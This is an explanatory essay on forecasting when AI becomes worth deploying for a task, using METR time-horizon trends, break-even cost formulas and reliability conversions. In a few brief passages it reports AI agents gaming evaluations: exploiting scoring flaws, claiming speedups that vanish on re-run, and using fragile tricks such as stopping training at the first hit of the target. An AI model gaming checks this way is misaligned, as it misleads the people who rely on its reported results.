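# Forecasting when AI will be good enough for a given task, and what a published capability trend can and cannot tell you

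## What is a capability curve, and what does it mean for one to cross a threshold?

A capability curve is a measure of AI performance plotted against the models' release dates, or a line fitted to those points. A published trend is a capability curve that a research group has released together with a fitted rate of growth. Managers and officials consult published trends to estimate when AI will be able to do a particular task, such as checking a tax return or moving a firm's billing records to a new database. They often have to decide something soon, such as whether to hire.

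A full forecast has four parts. The first is the deployment threshold, the level of performance at which handing the task to AI becomes worthwhile for whoever is responsible for it. This depends on how serious errors would be and how easily someone can catch them. The second is the capability date, when AI reaches that threshold. A capability date estimated from a trend is called a crossing date. The third is use, which begins once an organisation has bought, tested and adopted the system. The fourth is any effect of that use on productivity, growth or jobs. A published trend is evidence only about the capability date. Someone who concludes from a rising line that a profession will shrink in 2028 has made assumptions about the other three parts, often without noticing.

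The best-known published trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its unit, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. This is much easier for people outside the field to understand than a test score of 71%, because most people have some idea of what a programmer can get done in two hours.

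### How METR arrives at a time horizon

METR began the first version by assembling 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timing professionals with an average of about five years' experience on most of them. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and writing special code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

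The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded at it. (The geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times, and one very slow attempt raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average.) Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that had no human times. The share of tasks with estimated times has since grown. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), put it at 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's next version in their reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

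The models then attempt the same tasks. METR combines each model with a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and passes the results back to it, and calls the combination an agent. The agent made eight independent attempts at every task in the 2025 paper and makes six in the current procedure, which METR describes on the web page that carries the chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores each attempt. If a task yields a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at human level so that every attempt counts as either a success or a failure. Staff also look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and re-score them.

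METR now has, for each model, a set of successes and failures on tasks of known length. It fits a logistic curve to them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β to the successes and failures it observed. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, which is why h is called the 50% horizon. The fitted relation between task length and success, called the success-duration curve, is close to 100% for very short tasks, slopes down through the middle and flattens out near zero for very long ones.

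The same relation is easier to handle in log-odds. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 and a rate of 50% means even odds. The log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio: 0 for a 50% chance, about 1.39 for 80%, about −1.39 for 20%. On this scale the curve turns into a straight line:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Every doubling of task length, t, lowers the log-odds by the same amount, β, because the formula uses the logarithm of t. Going from one minute to two therefore lowers the log-odds as much as going from four hours to eight.

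A hypothetical model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. A four-hour task is one doubling above the horizon, so the log-odds of success are −0.6 and the chance of success is about 35%. The chance is 23% on an eight-hour task and 65% on a one-hour task. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds reach 1.39, which is 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 halvings below two hours, or about 24 minutes.

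Kwa and colleagues typically found a gap close to this fivefold one, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For some models the gap is much wider. When METR first scored Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR gives no horizon for 99% success. Estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken tasks could skew the result.

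The straight line is an approximation. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 26 models and allowed the line to bend, and it was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Elsewhere the line was close to straight, and the horizons of current models are well above the flat stretch.

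METR then plots each model's time horizon against its release date, using a vertical axis where equal distances represent equal multiplications, and fits a line to the frontier models, the best-performing ones available at each date. Steady doubling appears as a straight line on this chart, and the slope gives the doubling time, which is how long the best models' time horizon takes to double. Getting from one hour to a 40-hour week takes a little over five doublings, which is about three years at seven months per doubling, or about 19 months at 3.6 months per doubling. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding from the data, not an assumption of the method.

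### From under an hour to a working week

METR published the first version in March 2025. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of early 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes, with a confidence interval of 28 to 94 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in their data, was above the trend line, and they suggested that progress might have sped up since 2024.

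In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and named the new version Time Horizon 1.1. The suite grew to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, at 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. Part of this drop came from the change in tasks, which lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, making the trend steeper. METR thought the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

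A doubling time therefore means little without a start date and a set of tasks. The same release reports doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days, which would multiply the horizon in a year by about 3.6, 7 and 17 respectively.

In 2026, models approached the limit of what METR's task suite could measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, as 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to set an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Claude Mythos Preview followed in May at roughly 16 hours, which Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes as the upper edge of METR's range. METR added a notice to its chart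 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new version on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks, and that models did worse on those calling for judgment than on coding. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the headline figures, taken from the news site The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. Faisal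 doesn't give a success rate for the working-week figure, but METR's headline figures have been for a 50% success rate.

The original doubling time, from March 2025, was seven months, but both news reports give it as four when they compare it with the new pace. Four months is close to the 131 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2023. The new pace of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is modestly faster than that.

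| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | early 2025 | 1 hour | METR, Time Horizon 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | METR, Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | Lee |
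| Claude Mythos Preview | first half of 2026 | about 16 hours | Faster, Please! |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

The entries are not all based on the same tasks, and the last increase, from 16 hours to a working week, reflects both better models and a different test. METR also revises individual entries. GPT-5 has been listed at 2 hours 17 minutes, 3 hours 34 minutes and about 3 hours, depending on the task suite and on whether the figure predates METR's March 2026 correction of an error in its fitting.

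The slope of the trend line is more certain than its height. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were much less certain. Including people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Kwa and colleagues had already given a reason for the difference. If a suite happens to contain easy tasks, all the models' horizons are overestimated together, which raises the line without changing its slope. However, the doubling time itself could be biased if stronger programmers took on the harder tasks, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler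 could not test for this without more data from METR.

### Two common misreadings

When a headline such as The Decoder's describes tasks "lasting nearly five hours", the hours are how long the tasks take people, which is a measure of difficulty, not how long the AI works. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. Doing easy work for longer doesn't lengthen a model's horizon either. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is hard to split up, like debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes a new fault.

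The other misreading is to treat the horizon as a guarantee that the model can do every task of that length. At a 50% horizon, the model fails about half the time, and the failures are concentrated in particular tasks. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For a manager with one particular task in mind, "50%" is therefore mostly the chance that the task is one the model can do, and running the model again will often not change the result.

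The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. They are mostly software tasks with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within software, METR measures a task's length by how long it takes someone new to the project. On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained that code, and the AI agents' success matched what the contractors' times would predict. A "two-hour task" on METR's chart is therefore one that takes a newcomer two hours, and an experienced member of the team might finish it in under half an hour.

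### Crossing a threshold

Besides METR's trend, forecasters most often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI derives for each model from many benchmarks, or standard tests. A single benchmark can rank only the models that get some of it right and some of it wrong, and models pass through that range quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, therefore developed a statistical method for combining many benchmarks into one scale that covers a wider range of ability. ECI points don't measure hours of work, though Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points corresponds to a doubling of the 80% time horizon.

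On either chart, a threshold is a horizontal line at the level the task requires, and the crossing date is when the rising trend meets it. The two lines must use the same units and refer to the same success rate. Suppose the billing-records job would take a capable contractor four hours. METR's 50% horizon passed four hours at the end of 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5. If the manager needs the job to succeed four times out of five, the relevant measure is the 80% horizon, which was 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. METR's 80% chart, as Naam reproduces it, reaches four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. On METR's data, the same job therefore has two crossing dates some months apart, and which one applies depends on how much failure the manager can tolerate.

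In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated when AI would cross a threshold of 167 hours, or one month of human work. They chose that threshold partly because new employees start to be really useful to a company after about a month. The long-run trend crosses it in mid-2029, and the faster trend of 2024 and early 2025 crosses it about two years sooner. Both dates come from lines fitted to the 50% horizon of the best public model on tasks like METR's. Individual models may fall above the line, as o3 did, or below it.

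## How good must AI be at a task before it is worth handing over?

METR's chart uses the same 50% and 80% success rates for every task, but jobs differ in how reliable an AI must be. A programmer who can test code in a second may be happy with a tool that fails nine times out of ten, while a pharmacist could not accept one wrong prescription in a hundred. The required success rate depends on what an AI attempt costs, what it costs to check the result and redo the failures, and how much damage an uncaught error does. A forecaster can use those costs to calculate a break-even success rate, then convert it into a required time horizon.

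### The break-even success rate

Suppose a small firm pays a bookkeeper $200 to spend four hours reconciling its bank statements with its ledger. An AI attempt at the same job costs $10. The bookkeeper can check the result in an hour, for $50, and the check catches every error. If the attempt failed, the bookkeeper discards it and does the job by hand for $200.

If the AI succeeds with probability p, handing the job over costs an average of 10 + 50 + (1 − p) × 200 dollars. That is less than $200 when p is above 60/200, or 30%. An AI that fails two attempts out of three is therefore still barely worth using. At a 50% success rate, the average cost is $160.

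Now suppose the same AI does the same task, but nobody checks its work, and each error costs the firm $5,000 on average, through tax penalties or a supplier paid twice. The average cost becomes 10 + (1 − p) × 5,000 dollars. This stays below $200 only if the AI fails less than 3.8% of the time, so the threshold is a success rate of about 96%.

Bookkeepers make mistakes too. If this one makes a $5,000 error in 2% of jobs, doing the work by hand costs an average of $300 per job, including errors. The AI can then fail up to 5.8% of the time before it becomes the more expensive option, which lowers the required success rate to about 94%.

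Most real checks catch some errors and miss others. Let W be the cost of the work by hand, A the cost of an AI attempt, C the cost of the check, d the share of failures that the check detects, and L the loss from an error that gets through. Leaving human error aside, the break-even success rate is:

p* = 1 − (W − A − C) / (dW + (1 − d)L)

The top of the fraction is what the firm saves when the AI succeeds. The bottom is the average cost of a failure, where the firm has to redo the task if the check catches the failure and takes a loss if it doesn't.

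| Setting for the bookkeeping job | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|
| $50 check catches every error | 30% |
| $50 check catches 95% of errors | 68% |
| $50 check catches 90% of errors | 79% |
| No check, $5,000 per error | 96% |
| No check, and the bookkeeper errs 2% of the time | 94% |
| $50 check catches every error, but an AI attempt costs $100 | 75% |

If the check misses one error in ten, the threshold rises most of the way from 30% to 96%, because a tenth of the $5,000 cost of a missed error is more than the cost of redoing the job. The quality of the checking therefore matters about as much as the quality of the AI when a firm decides whether to hand over this task.

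The firm can stop checking at a second, higher threshold. If the check is perfect, this threshold is about 99%, where the $50 spent on checking each job equals the average loss it prevents. Between 96% and 99%, unchecked AI is cheaper than the bookkeeper, but checked AI is cheaper still.

Assuming $10 an attempt is fairly cautious. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, which would be $6 here. It also estimates that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. The philosopher Toby Ord has warned that the cost of running the best agents could grow faster than their time horizons, which would make them less competitive with people. If an attempt cost $100, as in the last row of the table, the AI would have to succeed three times out of four even with a perfect check.

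Fixing a failed attempt can also cost more or less than doing the job from scratch. If the bookkeeper can repair the AI's ledger for $100, handing over the job costs at most $160 and saves money at any success rate. If the repair takes longer than starting again and costs $300, the success rate needed to break even with a perfect check rises from 30% to 53%.

### What checking costs in practice

*GDPval*, a study by OpenAI researchers (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), measured most of these costs for office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned examples of their own work into 1,320 test tasks, covering 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's product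 with the professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

On those 220 tasks the professional's work took 404 minutes on average and cost $361. Reviewing an AI's version took 109 minutes and cost $86. Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated the cost of trying the AI once and doing the job by hand if the result wasn't good enough:

cost = AI attempt + review + (1 − w) × cost by hand

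Here w is the AI's win rate, the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred the AI's product. This is the bookkeeping formula, assuming the check makes no mistakes. The AI attempts cost so little that they can be ignored, so the break-even win rate is 86/361, or about 24%.

GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, which was below that level, and using it would have raised costs by about 11%. GPT-5 won 39% of the time and would have cut costs by about 15%. The professionals' work cost 474 times as much as GPT-5's attempts, but reviewing the output and redoing the failures erased nearly all of that advantage.

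Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the cost when the professional keeps asking the AI for new versions until one is good enough. If each attempt has a probability w of being good enough, this takes 1/w attempts on average, so the expected cost is the combined cost of one attempt and its review, divided by w. The break-even value of w stays the same, but the savings above it and the losses below it are larger. GPT-5 would have cut costs by nearly 40%, and GPT-4o would have almost doubled them.

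In that calculation, every attempt has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think this underestimates the AI, since a professional would improve the instructions after a failure and get quicker at reviewing. But a retry is less likely to work if failures are concentrated in particular tasks, as GPT-5's were in METR's tests. Suppose the AI can always do a third of the bookkeeping jobs, can never do another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. The first attempt succeeds half the time. After a failure, the job is probably one the AI can't do, and a second attempt succeeds only one time in six. That is below the 30% threshold, so the bookkeeper should take over after one failure.

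The GDPval formula favors AI by omitting the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, but disadvantages it by omitting the costs of faulty human work and of reviewing human work. When they asked experts to rate GPT-5's losing products, the experts called about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. That is at most 2% of everything GPT-5 produced. But GPT-5 saved about $54 a task, so if reviewers missed all the catastrophic products, an average loss of around $3,000 on each would cancel the saving.

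A model's success rate depends heavily on what counts as a success. In the same ratings, experts most often rated GPT-5's losing products "acceptable but subpar", and they rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. A firm that needs work to be usable, but not as good as a veteran's, would therefore see a considerably higher success rate from the same model.

### Asking people what the job requires

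Another way to set the requirement is to ask people who know the job. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Beyond AI Exposure* for 414 visual tasks, such as checking ingredients for spoilage. They asked for the highest error rate a worker could have and still count as qualified. The average answer corresponded to 92% accuracy.

Svanberg and colleagues then estimated the cost of building a computer vision system that would just meet each requirement. They reasoned that a less accurate system would be unable to replace anyone, and that a more accurate one would cost so much more that it would become worthwhile only later. In their formula, halving the error rate takes about 300 times as much training data. They also allowed about $1.8 million for engineers to build a system and $243,000 a year to maintain it. On those figures, firms would find it worth automating only 23% of the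 work, measured by wages. A bakery with five bakers might spend $14,000 a year on inspecting ingredients, far too little to justify the investment.

The 23% figure is now mainly of historical interest because it describes firms that each train their own system, whereas a firm that rents a general-purpose model pays per attempt. The method for setting the requirement remains more useful, and most of the same team used a version of it in a later paper.

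*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 2023 survey of 3,778 people and bases the accuracy required of AI on the typical error rate of people doing the job, rather than the highest acceptable rate. If most bookkeepers make errors in 2% of jobs but an employer would tolerate errors in 8%, AI would have to get 98% of jobs right by the paper's standard, but only 92% by the employer's.

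Li and colleagues also dropped the rule that AI must meet the requirement before it is any use. In their model, a firm can buy a less accurate system and pay people to do the part it can't handle. When each firm builds its own systems, about 11% of the pay for visual tasks is worth automating, mostly through partial automation. They conclude that partial automation is often cheapest even in the long run. But this depends heavily on how widely the development cost is shared. If one system serves everyone in the US economy who does the same task, they find that full automation is cheapest for 96% of that pay. General-purpose models, which developers sell to everyone, seem closer to that case than to each firm building its own.

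### Is human reliability the right bar?

For unchecked work, the break-even formula puts the AI's threshold at about 94% when the bookkeeper gets 98% of jobs right. The gap of about four percentage points is the $190 saved on each job divided by the $5,000 cost of an error. If errors cost $50,000, the gap shrinks to 0.4 points. The threshold approaches human reliability as errors become more expensive, but never exceeds it while AI is cheaper and its errors do no more harm than a person's. A firm that insisted on 99% would reject an AI that was right 98.5% of the time, even though it made fewer errors than the bookkeeper and cost a twentieth as much.

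An AI's errors may do more harm than a bookkeeper's if they are harder to spot, or if the same error turns up in every client's accounts at once. If the AI's errors cost $10,000 each and the bookkeeper's cost $5,000, the threshold rises to 97%.

An online essay, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, makes a similar case against METR's fixed success rates. The people METR hired to time its tasks often failed at them, especially the longer ones. A curve fitted to their results gives them a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's 137 minutes, and a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks. Requiring AI to succeed at 50% of very long tasks therefore holds it to a higher standard than these people met. The essay proposes measuring the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than people, which is where their curves of success rate against task length cross. For GPT-5 that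 was about 4.5 hours. By this measure, horizons had been doubling every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

The principle is sound, but METR's data can't support the measurement. In log-odds, both curves are straight lines with nearly the same slope, so a tiny change in either one moves the crossing point very far. For Claude Opus 4.5, the lines cross at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If people could complete half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the lines would cross at 36 minutes. The essay warns against taking the larger figure literally and calls for better data on human performance.

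A safer comparison uses success rates at the length of the task in question. For a four-hour task, the fitted curves give success rates of about 53% for Opus 4.5 and about 38% for people. Under the more favourable assumption about people, their rate is about 62%, so it is unclear which is ahead even on this comparison.

The right comparison for the bookkeeping job is with the people who do it now, and a firm can measure their error rate by auditing a sample of past work. The two human figures, 38% and 62%, are too low to be a sensible standard, because a bookkeeper who got that share of reconciliations right would soon lose the work. METR's contractors were attempting unfamiliar tasks, and METR believes they had too little incentive to finish the long ones.

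### Work that has no pass mark

Some tasks, such as making a program faster, are a matter of degree. An engineer can usually find some improvement, and the question is how much a given budget will buy. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure for this kind of work called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent is the better buy, and above it people are. The measure relies on the pattern METR has seen so far, in which agents make quick gains and then stall while people keep finding improvements, so there would be no horizon to report if agents stopped stalling.

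METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that a further 1% speedup would take roughly 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. It then let six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run.

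GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had expenditure horizons of $0, because their apparent gains vanished when METR re-ran their solutions. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached $3,300, with real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer judged that only about half of GPT-5.5's speedup and 60% of Opus 4.8's came from changes worth keeping. METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest, so the agents' contribution was small. These were not the strongest models of 2026, and their results are weak evidence of what later ones can do.

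The results depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people could deliver a 1% speedup for $1,000, the expenditure horizon of Opus 4.8 would be $120. If it cost them $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. A tenfold increase in the assumed cost raises the result more than a hundredfold, without any change in the AI. METR considers the ranking of the models more reliable than the dollar amounts.

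### When a low success rate is enough

A success rate of a few percent can be enough if a computer does the checking. If an automatic test costs $1 and catches every failure, the $10 attempt at a $200 job pays off above 5.5%. The NanoGPT runs worked roughly this way. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small adjustments to settings. Few of them helped, but that didn't matter because a timed run showed which ones did. The test has to measure the right thing, though. Some of the agents' speedups came from tricks such as stopping the training as soon as the model first reached the target score, which the maintainer rejected as too fragile to be useful.

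Checking doesn't help if it comes too late. Once a payment has gone to the wrong account or a program has deleted the only copy of a file, finding the error doesn't undo it. Other errors go unnoticed for a long time, like a misclassified expense that an audit finds two years later. In both cases the job belongs in the "no check" rows of the table, even if someone eventually looks at the work. Some work also takes almost as long to check as to do. If checking the reconciliation cost $190, the AI would have to succeed every time just to break even.

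High thresholds are also harder to verify. If an AI gets three trial jobs right in a row, the firm can be about 95% confident that its success rate is above 30%. To be equally confident that the rate is above 96.2%, the firm would need 78 correct jobs in a row, and someone would have to check every one.

A firm can sometimes lower the threshold without waiting for better AI. If it holds each payment for a day, the bookkeeper can spend an hour on a review that catches 95% of errors before any money leaves. That review lowers the break-even success rate for the same job from 96% to 68%.

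## How is the requirement placed on a published trend?

The bookkeeping job takes four hours and needs a success rate of anywhere from 30% to 96%, depending on how well someone checks the work. METR's main chart shows something else, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. To place the job on that chart, a forecaster has to calculate its required horizon, which is the 50% time horizon a model would need in order to do this job at the required success rate:

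required horizon = task length × context factor × field factor × reliability factor

The context factor adjusts for the people METR timed knowing less about the work than an employee does. The field factor adjusts for AI being better or worse at this kind of work than at software. The reliability factor converts from a 50% success rate to the rate the job needs.

### Whose four hours?

The firm's bookkeeper takes four hours to do the bank reconciliation, but she already knows which customers pay late and which account the owner uses for petty cash. The length to use is the time a capable outsider would need with only the files and instructions the AI gets, because METR's times come from newcomers and an AI model also starts without inside knowledge. The firm can measure this by giving the job to a temp. If the temp takes eight hours, the context factor, which is the outsider's time divided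 by the bookkeeper's, is two. The factor is probably smaller than the 5 to 18 that METR found on its own code, because bank reconciliations are much more alike from firm to firm than private code is. Writing down what the bookkeeper knows would reduce it, since the temp and the AI would both start with that knowledge.

A single timing is a weak basis for estimating a task's length. In a March note on how modelling choices affect its results, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of the true length. For researchers' estimates, the factor was four. If the length is wrong, the required horizon is wrong by the same factor, so a manager who guesses four hours should allow for one to 16 hours. Several timings narrow the range, and they should be combined with a geometric mean, as METR does. An ordinary average would be about 25% higher, according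 to a January note by METR (2026) on the limits of time horizons.

The figures below are for a temp who also takes four hours, so the context factor is one. The required horizon is proportional to the length of the task, so every figure would double if the temp took eight hours.

### Correcting for the field

Most of the evidence on other fields comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which draws on nine existing benchmarks. For some of these, METR had only each model's overall score, so it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own tasks (a β of about 0.6) and calculated the time horizon that would produce that score.

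In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate websites and ordinary computer programs, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months.

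If two fields improve at the same rate, the field factor is a fixed delay. For example, a factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months per doubling. If the rates differ, as they do between driving and programming, the factor grows every year, and the forecaster needs a separate trend for the slower field.

None of the nine benchmarks covers accounting. For the bookkeeping job, how the AI receives the work may matter more than the subject. If the AI has to click through an accounting program, a factor of 40 to 100 would turn four hours into 160 to 400 hours, before any allowance for reliability. However, that factor describes models from early 2025. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Later models may have largely overcome this narrow fault, so a forecaster would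 need to measure the factor again with current models.

If the firm exports its statements and ledger as files, the factor is probably much closer to one. METR's shortcut for overall scores gives a rough check. In OpenAI's GDPval study, experts rated GPT-5's work at least as good as the professional's 39% of the time, on tasks that took the professionals 404 minutes on average. With a β of 0.6, the shortcut gives a horizon of about four hours, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's own tasks. The calculation is crude because it gives every task the average length and counts a win or a tie as passing a test. Still, it gives no sign that this kind of office work is harder for AI than software, so a field factor of one is a reasonable starting point.

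In some fields, the length of a task barely predicts how hard it is for AI. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gentle decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which METR doesn't consider meaningful. Freelance programming jobs that pay more aren't reliably harder for AI either. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison if, for most models, doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. A firm can run the same test on its own work. If AI fails as often on small reconciliations as on large ones, a required horizon would be meaningless, and the firm should track the success rate instead.

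### When nobody has timed the task

A forecaster can also work backwards from how AI models do on a task. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, did this with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. They gave each model an ability θ, and each task a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of success is then

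p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Liu and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from the passes and failures of many models on several benchmarks. They then compared difficulty with human time on METR's 170 original tasks, for which human times were available. The logarithm of human time rose in a straight line with difficulty, which accounted for 81% of the variation, and each extra point of difficulty went with a 2.26-fold increase in human time. They could use this line to estimate the human time for any task that enough models had attempted.

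Liu and colleagues checked the method on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contests with recorded human solving times. For 92% of the tasks, the inferred time was between half and twice the recorded time. Two leading models consistently overestimated the times when working from task descriptions. Liu and colleagues also found that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven.

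Most of the office tasks in GDPval have inferred times of around 4 to 15 minutes, though the professionals took nearly seven hours on average. Lenient grading probably explains part of the gap, since an AI model graded the work without a professional's version to compare it with, and work with minor mistakes counted as a success. The rest of the gap suggests that a BRIDGE time is the length of a METR task that is equally hard for AI. That makes it a poor estimate of a professional's hours but useful for placing a task on METR's trend, because it already reflects the field and the missing context. A forecaster who uses it should set the factors for both to one.

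The method can't place a task that every model fails. Liu and colleagues had to drop the Cybench tasks that no model solved, but forecasters are often asked about tasks that models can't do yet.

### Converting the success rate

The remaining step is reliability. The simplest rule comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, who suggested that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon, T50, is its half-life:

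p = 2^(−t / T50)

An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. This would happen if a long task were a chain of steps, each of which had to succeed, and the agent couldn't recover from a mistake. Solving for the half-life gives the required horizon:

required horizon = t × ln 2 / (−ln p)

At 95% success the reliability factor is 0.693 / 0.0513, or 13.5, so the four-hour job needs a horizon of 54 hours.

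METR's logistic curve gives a different answer, which depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The ratio of a model's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon, R, captures that steepness. On the log-odds scale the curve is a straight line, and 80% success is ln 4 above 50%. The required horizon is therefore

required horizon = t × R^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / ln 4)

For 95% success, the exponent is 2.12. Claude Mythos Preview had horizons of about 16 hours and 4 hours, a ratio of 4, which makes the required horizon 76 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of 10.7, which raises the required horizon to 615 hours. The table also gives results for a ratio of 5, which METR's average β of 0.6 implies.

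| Required success rate | Half-life model | Logistic, ratio 4 (Mythos Preview) | Logistic, ratio 5 (average slope) | Logistic, ratio 10.7 (Opus 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 hours | 1.7 hours | 1.5 hours | 0.9 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 12 hours | 16 hours | 20 hours | 43 hours |
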